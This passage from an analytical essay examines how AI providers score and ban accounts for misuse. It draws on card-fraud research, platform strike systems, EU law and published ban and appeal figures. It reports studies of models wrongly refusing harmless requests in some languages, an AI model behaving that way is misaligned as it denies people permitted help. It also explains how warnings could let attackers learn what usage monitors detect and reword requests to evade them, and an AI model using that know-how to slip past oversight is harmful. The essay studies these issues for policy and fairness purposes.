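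The terminal's history added another 12% online and 16% in shops, without any further information about the customer. If thieves use ten stolen cards at one shop, the shop's record may show the pattern before any single card's record does. AI providers can likewise look for a prompt or internet address that many accounts share, as Anthropic did when it investigated distillation.

Much of the benefit came from a very short payment history. Lucas and colleagues also built scores from hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences. These scores used only the current payment and the two before it, for both the card and the terminal. Adding them to a model with no other history raised the result from 0.212 to 0.298 online and from 0.082 to 0.152 in shops. Extending the sequences to five or seven payments brought no clear improvement. The data covered only three months, so the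 study can't rule out a benefit from longer records, but it doesn't support keeping scores for years.

History is also least useful for cards and terminals that have little of it. The main experiments left out about 20% of payments because their histories were too short to compute the sequence scores. In the test data for shops, these payments made up 22% of all payments but 53% of the fraud. Online, their share of the fraud was about the same as their share of payments. When the researchers included these payments and set the missing scores to zero, the sequence scores still helped. An AI provider similarly lacks history whenever a banned user returns with a new account.

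### Why AI misuse is harder to score

A bank usually uses a card's history to judge whether the person paying is the cardholder. The customer is normally the victim, and unusual spending suggests a thief is using the card. The method should therefore work fairly well for detecting stolen AI accounts. If a hospital's security team normally sends 200 requests a day from one city and its account suddenly sends 10,000 from another, the provider has good reason to check.

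Comparing an account with its own history works less well when the user has misused it since the day it opened, because misuse is that account's normal behaviour. To find such a user, a provider has to compare the account with those of known misusers. Lucas and colleagues did something similar when they trained half of their sequence models on histories that contained fraud. This comparison requires reliable examples of misuse, which banks can collect much more easily than AI providers can.

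If a bank approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder often notices and disputes it. The bank then learns of its model's mistake through the resulting chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant. If the bank stops a genuine payment, it can text the customer and find out within minutes. Some customers dispute purchases they really made, and others use a different card after a payment is blocked without reporting the mistake, but the bank still learns the outcome of enough payments to adjust its thresholds.

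An AI provider that refuses to write an exploit rarely learns whether the user was a defender or an attacker. If it writes the exploit and someone later uses it to break into a hospital, the hospital probably won't know which AI wrote it. OpenAI did learn what the Tumbler Ridge shooter did later, but only after the killings, and one case can't show how many similar accounts were harmless.

Without data on outcomes, a provider can't properly check whether its scores are calibrated. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 accounts a 10% chance of misuse, about 100 of them should be misusing the service. In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) found no evidence on calibration in any of 18 sources about using large language models to detect or investigate fraud. The survey covers little of banks' traditional card scoring, so the gap is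 mainly in the newer methods that AI companies would probably use. Gabani also found little research on appeals or on whether methods that work in one field also work in another.

Feedback is better when reviewers can judge misuse from the content alone. A trained reviewer can usually tell whether an image shows child abuse, whereas an exploit looks the same whoever requested it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new classifier for child abuse images would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 300 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 300, and precision would rise from 30% to 58%. At fal, a company that tested the classifier, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously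 unknown abuse material.

### When a declined payment becomes a record

A declined payment is usually a brief nuisance, because the customer can call the bank or use another card. But if the bank decides that the customer is the fraudster, it may close the account, which can interrupt wage deposits and rent payments, and it may report the customer to a database that other banks search.

In Britain, many banks and lenders share such reports through Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation. Suppose a student lets a friend move £2,000 through the student's account, and the money turns out to be stolen. The bank may record that the student misused the account, and the record can last up to six years. Cifas doesn't allow its members to refuse someone automatically because of a record, but a cautious bank may still turn the student away. In the United States, ChexSystems collects reports of closed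 bank accounts and generally keeps them for five years. Mastercard runs a similar list of merchants whose payment services banks have terminated.

These databases catch people who would otherwise take the same fraud from bank to bank, but they also spread mistakes. If three banks refuse the student because of one record, their refusals may look like three separate judgements, even though the later banks may never have seen the original payments. Cifas tries to limit such errors by requiring evidence strong enough for a report to the police, a much higher standard than a suspicious score. People can also challenge a record, first through the bank that filed it and then through Cifas.

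AI companies have begun to share information about online child sexual exploitation. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme in which technology companies exchange signals about it. The case for sharing is strong because the harm is severe and offenders can move between services. It would be weaker for cybersecurity flags. If OpenAI's classifiers repeatedly flag a security teacher by mistake, the teacher can still switch to Anthropic and start afresh, but a shared database would remove that option. In a case about credit scoring, European courts have already considered how far one company's score may determine another's decision.

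### How strikes work on YouTube and Facebook

A strike is a recorded violation that can lead to penalties if more follow. The main platforms publish the steps in their strike systems, whereas AI providers have described account scores without publishing equivalent steps.

On YouTube, a first violation usually brings only a warning, which expires after 90 days if the user takes a short training course. Another violation of the same policy within that time may lead to a strike. Each strike expires after 90 days. The first stops the user from posting for a week, a second within 90 days stops them for two more weeks, and three within 90 days can end the channel. A single case of severe abuse can end a channel immediately.

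YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* (2019) reported that 98% of users never broke the rules and that 94% of those who received a first strike never received a second. YouTube presented the 94% as proof that its system worked, but it had no comparison group of people who broke the rules and received no strike. Many of the users who received only one strike may have broken a rule by accident and would have stopped anyway, and others may have given up posting.

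If about 2% of users ever break the rules and 6% of those with one strike get another, a past strike predicts roughly triple the risk, though part of that increase may reflect how much people post. A prediction that a user with one strike will get a second would still be wrong 94% of the time.

Meta used to impose long penalties on Facebook users quickly, including 30-day bans on posting. Users called this "Facebook jail". The Oversight Board (2023), an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, said that it and many civil society groups had long worried that the penalties could be disproportionate and opaque. In February 2023 Meta moved towards warnings and explanations. Bickert (2023) explained in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* that account restrictions would now typically begin at the seventh violation. According to Silicon Republic, users with fewer strikes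 could still face minor limits, such as being unable to post in groups.

Bickert, then Meta's vice president of content policy, gave the example of someone who jokes "I'm on my way to kidnap you" before taking a friend to dinner. Meta found that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days. This supports warning people first, but just over 20% did reoffend, and the true number is probably higher because some violations go undetected. Meta did not publish the rate for users without strikes, so this figure alone isn't enough to judge how much a few strikes reveal about a person.

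Long bans had also made persistent offenders harder to identify, because a person who can't post produces no new violations for Meta to count. Suppose a platform closes accounts at the seventh violation, and someone breaks the rules every day they can post. Without temporary bans, the platform closes the account in a week. If each of the first six violations brings a 30-day ban, closing the account takes more than six months.

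Meta could be this lenient because it still removed every post that broke the rules. Bickert therefore expected no material change in how much prohibited content people saw. An AI provider can likewise block a harmful request without acting against the account. But if its monitor misses the request, the provider can't take back the answer the way a platform can take down a post.

### Letting people clear a strike

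Meta has since given most first-time offenders a way to remove a strike. According to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025), these users can appeal or complete a short lesson about the rule. The option is available once every 12 months and excludes the most severe violations. Between January 12 and April 10, 2025, about 7.1 million eligible Facebook users viewed the notice, 2.6 million started the lesson and 2.1 million finished it.

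Most users who started the lesson also answered a survey. Nearly half said they hadn't known the rule, and more than 35% said Meta had misunderstood their post. Users have a reason to make excuses, and those who ignored the lesson may differ from those who took it. But if many of the 35% were right, some wrongly accused users may be taking the lesson because it is quicker than an appeal. Their strike is then removed, but Meta doesn't learn that its classifier made a mistake. Meta's figures also don't show whether people who took the lesson broke fewer rules afterwards.

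Meta's *Counting strikes* describes other limits. All strikes expire after one year, and for most violations Meta doesn't count posts more than 90 days old. If it removes several posts at once without notifying the user each time, it may count them as one strike. The user had no warning between the posts, and so no chance to change. The same reasoning supports counting an AI account's related flags as one incident, since a programmer whose coding agent triggers 40 flags overnight hasn't ignored any warnings.

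### Facebook's rating of people who report posts

Facebook has also scored users on how reliable their reports are. The South China Morning Post's *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news*, a reprint of a 2018 Washington Post article, describes a rating between zero and one. Facebook asked users to report false news, but some reported articles only because they disagreed with them or wanted to harm a publisher.

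Tessa Lyons, the product manager responsible for work against misinformation, explained part of the method in remarks quoted by Boing Boing. If fact-checkers had confirmed a person's earlier report, Facebook might give that person's later reports more weight than those of someone who reported articles indiscriminately. Facebook did not publish a formula, but a simple version could be:

trust = (confirmed reports + 1) / (checked reports + 2)

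A new user would start at 0.5. Someone with eight of ten reports confirmed would score 0.75, while someone with ten of 98 confirmed would score 0.11, despite having made more correct reports.

This rating had two advantages over an AI provider's account score. Outside fact-checkers judged whether a user's earlier reports were right, and a low rating affected only how much attention Facebook paid to that user's later reports. The user could still read and post. Using the rating to decide whose posts to remove would have been much harder to defend, because a person who misjudges news articles isn't necessarily more likely to break other rules.

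Lyons said that users had no single reputation score and that the rating was one of thousands of behavioural clues. Relying on many clues gives some protection against misuse of the rating, but it also makes Facebook's judgement harder to understand. The Columbia Journalism Review observed that Facebook kept the criteria secret from the people it rated. Publishing the criteria could have helped people manipulate the rating, and AI providers have the same reason to keep their thresholds private.

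### What Article 23 requires

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Platforms must also suspend the processing of complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. In both cases, the platform must first give a warning, and the suspension must last for a reasonable period.

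The platform has to judge each case individually and consider at least:

- the number of illegal items or unfounded complaints within a given time
- their proportion of everything the person posted or submitted in that time
- the gravity of the misuse and its consequences
- the person's intention, where the platform can identify it

Considering both the number and the proportion of illegal posts avoids some of the errors of using either alone. Five illegal posts out of six suggest an account that exists to break the law, while five out of 5,000 might come from a careless administrator of a busy page. Serious misuse can still outweigh a low proportion. Platforms must also explain their policy in their terms, with examples of what they take into account and how long suspensions last.

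Article 23 probably does not govern most account scoring by AI providers. It applies to services that store users' content and spread it to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot is not spread to the public. It also concerns content so clearly illegal that an ordinary person could recognise it as such, but asking for an exploit may violate a provider's policy without being illegal.

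OpenAI's report for 2024 under the Act listed penalties narrower than account termination for its more public features, such as shared conversations and the store for customised versions of ChatGPT. These included disabling a shared link or removing a customised version from the store. OpenAI could terminate the whole account for uploading child sexual abuse material or repeatedly uploading other prohibited content. Narrower penalties are worth using in private chats as well. For example, a provider that suspects someone of misusing a coding agent could restrict their access to the agent but still let them translate text.

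### OpenAI's child-safety warnings

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI introduced a published sequence of penalties for ChatGPT users who try to obtain material that sexualises children. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes the measures as a way to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help. After an attempt, ChatGPT shows a warning that explains the consequences and offers specialist support. OpenAI removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, though the support remains available. Repeated violations may lead to longer suspensions and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that repeat offenders risk permanent removal.

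The first step is stricter than the usual first warning from YouTube or Facebook because it includes a one-day suspension. But those platforms exclude the most serious violations from their strike systems, and Meta may disable an account after a single post that exploits children. OpenAI had earlier described banning accounts whose users tried to get ChatGPT to write sexual stories about minors. The new sequence gives at least some people who try to obtain such material another chance.

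That leniency is easier to justify for a failed request than for a post. A person who posts an abusive image has already harmed the child it shows. When ChatGPT refuses to produce one, a warning may reach the person before they look elsewhere. An immediate permanent ban could send them to a service with weaker safeguards without any offer of help. OpenAI developed the approach with child-protection organisations and researchers. According to Technopolis News, one of them, the University of Tasmania's Joel Scanlan, independently evaluated a trial of such warnings. It will be difficult to measure whether the warnings reduce attempts or just move them to other services, because OpenAI can't see what a person does elsewhere.

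A false alarm could distress a user, such as an abuse survivor describing what happened to them. Removing the conversation also takes away the text that the survivor would want to quote in an appeal. OpenAI lets users appeal against warnings, temporary suspensions and closures through a link in the notification email. A review may take longer than a 24-hour suspension, but it still matters if OpenAI would otherwise count the mistake towards a longer suspension. OpenAI's general help page on warnings and suspensions gives no expiry period for warnings, whereas YouTube and Meta publish expiry periods for their strikes.

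### What AI providers can borrow

The card study gives AI providers good reason to use recent history, but they can't set thresholds as banks do without knowing which accounts actually misused the service. To get some of this evidence, a provider could have human reviewers check a random sample of flagged accounts, including those its automated systems cleared on a second look. It could also learn from trusted access when a tester with many flags later proves that the work was authorised. The provider could then check which classifiers caused the false alarm.

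Providers could test warnings better than YouTube and Meta did. For example, a provider could take 10,000 accounts with a few low-severity flags and randomly send half of them an explanation of the rule, while leaving the other half alone. If both groups remained under the same request-level monitoring, a difference in later violations would measure the explanation's effect. The provider would also need to check whether people had stopped using the service.

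Expiry dates, explanations and a single count for each incident should transfer well, because they address problems that any system that tracks users over time will have. The number of chances a user gets should depend more on the harm at stake and on how often the request-level monitor fails. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of harmful cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test. If each attempt had that chance of detection, an attacker would get about 1.7 harmful answers, on average, before a ban at the seventh detection, compared with about 0.24 before a ban at the first. Seven chances may be reasonable for insults or spam, but they are too many for help with attacks on a power grid. However, a ban after one detection would affect many more innocent people, and it would achieve little if the attacker could immediately open another account.

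## Wrongful flags, unequal burdens and appeals

The number of innocent people a provider restricts or bans depends on how rare misuse is, how often the detector errs, and how heavily each person uses the service.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Suppose an AI provider has 10 million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to people who are misusing the service. Its detector catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

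- misusers flagged: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900
- innocent users flagged: 0.001 × 9,999,000 ≈ 10,000
- precision: 900 / 10,900 ≈ 8%

About eleven in twelve of the flagged accounts are innocent. Catching more misusers would hardly change this, because even a detector that caught all 1,000 would have a precision of only 9%. Lowering the false positive rate would help much more. At a rate of 0.01%, precision would be 47%, and to reach 90%, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent account in 100,000.

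Human review can remove many of the errors. If reviewers judge 95% of the flagged accounts correctly, they will uphold the flags on 855 misusers and about 500 innocent people, which raises precision to 63%. At 15 minutes per account, the work takes about 2,700 hours, which a large company can staff. But to win an appeal, each of those 500 people would have to convince the provider that both its software and its staff were wrong.

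### Why heavy users draw more false flags

When a provider counts flags, a heavy user's risk grows much faster than the number of requests. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, and the provider restricts an account at its third flag in a month. If the errors are independent, an innocent user's chance of a restriction is approximately:

P(3 or more flags) = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

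Here m is the number of false flags a user can expect in a month. A user who sends 2,000 requests a month can expect two false flags and has a 32% chance of reaching the limit. A user who sends 50 can expect 0.05 and has about a 0.002% chance. The heavier user sends 40 times as many requests but is about 16,000 times as likely to reach the limit. Over a year, the heavier user has a 99% chance of reaching it at least once.

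Scoring the share of requests that draw flags protects heavy users. If the provider acts only when flags reach 1% of a month's requests, the heavy user needs 20 flags, which will practically never happen by chance. But one flag in 50 requests is already 2%, so the light user has a 5% chance of a restriction. The provider can fix this by also requiring at least three flags, but an attacker who sends 2,000 requests can still draw 19 flags a month without consequences, where the simple count would have stopped them at the third.

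A better rule compares each user's flags with the number expected from errors alone. A limit of ten flags would catch an innocent user who sends 2,000 requests about 0.005% of the time, close to the light user's risk under a limit of three. The attacker could then draw at most nine flags a month without reaching the limit, instead of 19. The provider has to know its monitor's error rate on ordinary traffic to set such limits.

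One false flag per 1,000 requests may be optimistic. *PGuard* (2026) reports that different versions of its safety filter blocked, on average, between 3.7% and 5% of text queries in real, harmless traffic, though at most 0.6% of queries that combined text with images. At an error rate of 4%, a person who sends only 50 text requests a month can expect two false flags, and so has the same 32% risk as the heavy user above. The large companies' own monitors may make fewer errors, and a provider need not count every blocked request against the account. But a provider that did count the blocks from such a filter would soon restrict a large share of its ordinary customers.

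### What Anthropic's appeal figures show

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals. The latest are in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the oldest are in *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
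| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold, and the success rate of appeals more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. A single faulty detector could also have produced a large batch of wrongful bans that were easy to reverse. Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by reason for the ban, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

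Many of these bans may have had nothing to do with dangerous requests. In August 2025, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) mentioned only violations of the company's usage policy, which covers what people do with Claude. By January 2026, Anthropic also listed violations of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. Anthropic may have updated the wording to match an existing practice, or it may have started counting more kinds of bans. Either way, the totals are little help in judging how accurately it detects people who want help with malware or weapons.

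The number of wrongful bans is even harder to estimate, because only about 3.5% of bans in early 2026 led to an appeal. If Anthropic's only mistakes were the bans it reversed, 0.4% of bans were wrong. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That second figure is probably far too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, and someone who opens 500 fake accounts with a script adds 500 bans and probably no appeals. But some innocent users miss the email or switch to another chatbot, and reviewers can reject a justified appeal. Checking a random sample of bans, including unappealed ones, would narrow the range.

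OpenAI's headline figures don't allow even this rough comparison. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and for reports of child sexual abuse material (126,597 reports in the first half of 2026), but none for bans or appeals. OpenAI also files yearly data under the EU's Digital Services Act. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions, and that one piece of content can produce several recorded actions. Treating each "suspension" as a person locked out of ChatGPT would therefore overstate how many people were locked out.

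OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 describes the process for penalizing accounts but gives no error rate for those penalties. According to the report, an automated system tracks each account's history of violations and warns users that they may lose their accounts. Human reviewers typically judge the individual violations that can lead to termination, and a human also reviews appeals. This division of work is sensible, but some users describe a different experience of appeals.

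### Errors that OpenAI acknowledged

In February 2026, some users of OpenAI's Codex found that an older model was answering their requests. OpenAI was rerouting requests from accounts that its systems linked to suspicious cybersecurity activity, and a bug reportedly led it to flag some users by mistake. In a Hacker News discussion, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), one user wrote that the agent suddenly became slower and felt different one afternoon. The user turned on detailed logs and saw that GPT-5.2 had responded.

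At first, people could easily miss that OpenAI had rerouted them. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted OpenAI's plan to notify people when it rerouted them and to include a link to its trusted-access programme. Without a notice, a programmer might blame the model or their own instructions for poor results, and would have no reason to appeal.

A more serious error followed on June 5, when an "issue" caused OpenAI to suspend some accounts incorrectly, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status log. OpenAI restored access and then found more affected users that evening. It closed the incident the next morning, after emailing people about their accounts and subscriptions. A local news article, *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*, reports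 that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved or publicly explain the cause.

Some users say that appealing made their position worse. *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026) describes how Madbaron, who lives in the Baltics, woke up to a ban before most of OpenAI's American users did, appealed immediately and was rejected. Madbaron says that OpenAI told people later that day to wait, and then restored the accounts of those who hadn't appealed. Support staff wrote that they could not override a final decision, even where a reviewer had rejected the appeal "before a broader fix was in place".

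OpenAI disputes that the error affected Madbaron. Its representative replied that the company had banned this account a day before the mass suspension, and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. Another case is equally unclear. In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella reports getting a ban email on June 5 and an automated rejection of the appeal. OpenAI's representative confirmed that an issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts, but later said the responsible team had reviewed this one and stood by its decision.

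Outsiders can't tell who is right in either case, but the support email exposes a weakness in the appeals process. If a provider discovers that a fault caused wrongful bans, its earlier rejections of appeals are unreliable, and it should reopen those appeals without waiting for users to ask.

A faulty update can also cause the same mistake about thousands of people at once. The blog article *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* covers an update to Codex on July 9, 2026 that changed the instructions for Guardian, an automated reviewer of the agent's actions. Guardian then mistook ordinary uploads of code to programmers' own private repositories for data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later. Guardian was judging single actions, and the article doesn't suggest that its judgements counted towards account scores. A provider that does count such flags has to delete them as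 well as roll back the update. Otherwise, a programmer whose uploads were flagged ten times that week will still have a bad record after the fault is fixed.

### Disputed "cyber abuse" cases

In other cases, the only evidence of a mistake is the user's own description of what happened. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, tanwe describes working as a recruiter for cybersecurity jobs and pasting candidates' CVs into ChatGPT to screen them. The CVs contained phrases such as "exploit development" because the candidates had done such work for clients. OpenAI closed the account for cyber abuse and rejected the appeal with what the recruiter recognised as a standard message. A representative then moved the case to a private support ticket.

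If the recruiter's story is accurate, words describing other people's past jobs triggered the classifier. That is plausible, and a reviewer who read the prompts should have spotted the mistake within a minute. But the recruiter probably wouldn't have mentioned anything that supported OpenAI's decision, and OpenAI doesn't publicly discuss the contents of accounts.

Two programmers who received warnings also describe ordinary work. sergeykomlev, whose warning did not identify the request behind it, had been building a tool that let users of a company's own platform export their records. horiyuko157 reports in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* using Codex only for web pages and an editor for writing them. OpenAI's representative suggested that the editor might have triggered the detection, because some development work can resemble misuse, and added that detailed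 information about a detection "may not always be available". Exporting account records can also resemble misuse, since a thief with a stolen password would want the same tool.

### Dialect and language

Detectors wrongly flag some groups more often than others, and counting flags magnifies the difference. Suppose two people each send 500 harmless requests a month, and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of one person's requests and 0.2% of the other's. If three flags in a month trigger a restriction, the first person has a 1.4% chance of being restricted and the second an 8% chance, which is nearly six times the risk for twice the error rate. A difference in error rates that looks tolerable when a provider tests single requests can therefore lead to a large difference in how often accounts are restricted.

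*Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, cites studies from 2017 and 2019 in which content moderation systems systematically flagged African American English as offensive. It attributes penalties of this kind to misleading associations between harm and a text's surface form, such as its spelling and grammar. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that features of the dialect produce disproportionate flags even in texts with no explicit racial identifiers.

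The training data is part of the cause. Developers filter out harmful text, and according to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), these filters disproportionately remove text written by or about minorities. A model trained on less text in a dialect is then more likely to misread it. Most of this research concerns offensive language, so it doesn't establish that a monitor for cyberattacks or biological weapons makes the same mistakes, but it gives providers a strong reason to test for them.

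The evidence on languages is more recent and more detailed. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measured how often three openly available models refused harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones:

| Language | Apertus | Olmo | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 14.3% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| Arabic | 7.5% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| Chinese | 8.6% | 10.2% | 5.9% |
| Czech | 7.0% | 47.9% | 11.3% |
| Dutch | 14.6% | 38.9% | 4.8% |

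Llama refused Amharic speakers about five times as often as Dutch speakers, but Olmo refused Dutch speakers more often. Which language is at a disadvantage depends on the model, so a provider has to test its own model rather than rely on another company's results. *IndicJR* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, likewise found that false refusals clustered in particular model-language pairs. Some of those refusals included the false statement that the user had supplied no text.

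These are model refusals, not account flags, but classifiers can have similar faults. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a multilingual safety classifier, warns that a classifier can learn to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger. A chemistry student who writes in Amharic would then get a higher score than one who asks the same question in Dutch. The causes also vary by language. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined models that refused to rewrite hateful sentences politely. It linked many of the mistakes in Spanish to swear words, and more of those in French to misunderstood meaning. Teaching a model to tolerate swear words would therefore help Spanish users much more than French users.

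Better training can shrink these gaps considerably. After further multilingual safety training, Apertus and Llama refused at most 1.2% of the harmless requests in each of the five languages above. OpenAI reports that its 2024 moderation classifier improved on the old one in 98% of the languages it tested. In Polish and Vietnamese, among others, the new classifier did better than the old one did in English. These results don't show that the new classifier makes equally few mistakes in every language.

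### Work, location and disability

Some people draw more flags because of their jobs. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* acknowledges that monitoring may affect developers and security professionals while the company adjusts its classifiers. A penetration tester who sends 2,000 requests a month will draw about 20 flags if a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them instead of 0.1%. Even the more generous limit of ten flags, which suits an ordinary heavy user, would restrict the tester almost every month. The *Guardian* article lists suspected triggers for Codex's classifier, including "token" and "payload", which programmers use every day. The list comes from users' complaints, not a controlled test.

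A person's location can also lead to a restriction, whatever they have asked. OpenAI gives customers in Italy 60 days to complete an age check, then disables their accounts until they do. An adult who lacks a suitable document or misses the email loses access without having done anything suspicious. Neither an overdue age check nor a ban for using Claude from an unsupported region is evidence of dangerous intent, so a provider shouldn't let either raise a misuse score.

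None of the studies above measured false flags among disabled people. The exposure calculation gives some reason for concern, because a person who relies on a chatbot to write messages or operate a computer may send far more requests than other users. Losing the account would also harm that person more. A provider can't easily check for this unfairness without asking people about their disabilities, which many would rightly resent. It could instead recruit disabled volunteers to test the service and compare their flags with those of other users who send as many requests.

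### Notice, review and narrower penalties

Users need notice before they can correct a mistake. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* calls a warning a chance to adjust before a suspension, but it lists only general causes, such as "excessive or abnormal usage patterns", so a programmer who reads it still won't know what to change. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) promises to reverse a penalty if an appeal succeeds, but says only that the company "may" notify users with details and reasons. For requests that it repeatedly blocks by mistake, OpenAI asks users to send support the exact message, the time and the request ID. This works well for a single block, but someone warned about a month of activity has no request ID to send.

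Human review matters most where intent is unclear. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that trained staff look at flagged conversations in context, because automated systems can miss intent or nuance. At 15 minutes each, reviewing Anthropic's 11.4 million bans this way would have occupied more than 3,000 full-time reviewers for six months, while reviewing its 398,000 appeals would have needed about 110. A provider can therefore give everyone who appeals a careful human answer, even if software has to handle the large number of fake accounts.

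Outside reviewers could check the provider's judgement, but only if they could see what the user wrote. The Appeals Centre, an independent body that settles disputes between social media platforms and users in the EU, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms often fail to send it the disputed content. When that happens, it decides in the user's favour on procedural grounds. Users regularly write to it in frustration about the process, probably because such a decision doesn't settle whether they broke the rules. An outside reviewer of an AI account would have the same problem if the provider had deleted the conversations and kept only the scores.

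Letting flags expire helps the great majority of people, who never appeal. Consider​ing a light user who sends 50 requests a month and is falsely flagged once per 1,000 requests on average, the chance of having three active flags at some point in a year is about 0.02% if each flag lasts a month and about 2.3% if flags last all year. To avoid helping patient attackers, the provider could let only mild flags expire quickly and keep serious ones that a human has confirmed.

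Narrow penalties reduce the harm of the mistakes that remain. rvarella mainly asked to retrieve years of work, and OpenAI's representative pointed to a privacy portal where people can request a copy of their data. A provider could go further and let suspended users read and download their old conversations, unless the material is illegal. This would give misusers no new help from the model, and it would let innocent users continue their work elsewhere and find the passage that might have caused the flag.

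### How much a provider should explain

Many people who lose an account mainly want to know why. heise online's *DSA Report* states that Germany's regulator received about 2,000 complaints in 2025 about possible violations of the Digital Services Act by online platforms, almost 150% more than in the previous, shorter reporting year. Poor explanations for account suspensions were among the main grievances. sergeykomlev asked OpenAI to identify the request, the rule and, briefly, the behaviour that led to a warning. OpenAI's representative called the feedback useful but gave no timeline for acting on it.

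The argument against giving detailed reasons is that they can help abusers evade detection. Gabani observes that companies find it difficult to publish work on trust and safety without exposing details that an adversary could use. If an attacker runs 100 accounts and each receives a warning naming the request that caused it, the attacker soon has 100 examples of what the monitor detects and can reword later requests to avoid it.

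This risk may justify keeping thresholds secret, but it is a weaker reason to hide which rule a user supposedly broke, since the rules are public and an attacker already knows the purpose of the attack. Telling a user which request was flagged also reveals nothing new if the system blocked it at the time. The risk is greatest for requests that the system answered and flagged only later, because disclosing those flags shows the user what the provider can detect in hindsight.

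A provider could always tell a flagged user which rule was applied, and identify any flagged request it had already blocked. In other cases, it could give the full explanation to a user who has verified their identity, or to an independent reviewer who can challenge the decision for the user. An attacker with a stolen identity might still learn something from the explanation. However, an attacker can open another account and try again, while an innocent programmer who gets no explanation may repeat the same harmless work and lose their account.

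## Whether European law treats account scores as profiling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts some decisions that software makes about people without human involvement and gives those people a right to an explanation. It applies to American companies that offer services to people in the EU. Whether it helps a chatbot user depends on what the provider did to the account and how.

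Suppose Marta, a freelance programmer in Lisbon, pays for a chatbot and uses it to test clients' websites with their permission. Her provider uses the simple score described earlier, in which an ordinary flag adds 2 points, a jailbreak attempt adds 4, and the total halves every seven days. On day 0 she asks for a working exploit, and the monitor blocks the answer. The same happens on day 7. On day 14 she pastes in jailbreak prompts because a client wants to know whether its chatbot can resist them. Her score rises to 5.5, above the threshold of 5, and software switches her account to stricter filters. Those filters flag two more harmless requests, on days 15 and 16. Her score reaches 8.3, above the threshold of 8, and the software closes her account without any employee having reviewed the flags or the decisions.

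### Where a blocked request and a score part ways

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, in particular to analyse or predict things such as reliability or behaviour. When the monitor blocked Marta's first request, it processed personal data, since the request came from an account in her name. But this was probably not profiling, because the monitor evaluated only the text and would have blocked the same words from anyone.

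The score is different because it combines what Marta did on five days into one judgement of how risky she is, and the provider treats her later questions differently because of it. The definition mentions prediction only as an example of evaluation, so a provider would have a weak objection if it argued that the score only records violations and predicts nothing. A bare list of blocked requests, kept so that Marta can appeal, would probably fall outside the definition, but it becomes profiling once the provider uses it to rate her.

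The provider refused Marta's requests on days 15 and 16 because of her score; the normal filters would have let both through. The refusals are therefore consequences of profiling, even though they look like ordinary blocked requests and each also involved reading a text.

The GDPR protects people, so a score for an organisation's account, such as a bank's API account, is usually not personal data. The hashed safety identifiers that developers send for their users are harder to classify. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), accepted that coded data can be personal for whoever holds the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. An AI provider could cite that ruling to argue that the identifiers are not personal data for it, but the argument would be somewhat weak, because the provider uses the code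 to single out one user and sometimes to block that user. It also receives the user's prompts, which may contain a name.

### A lawful reason to keep score

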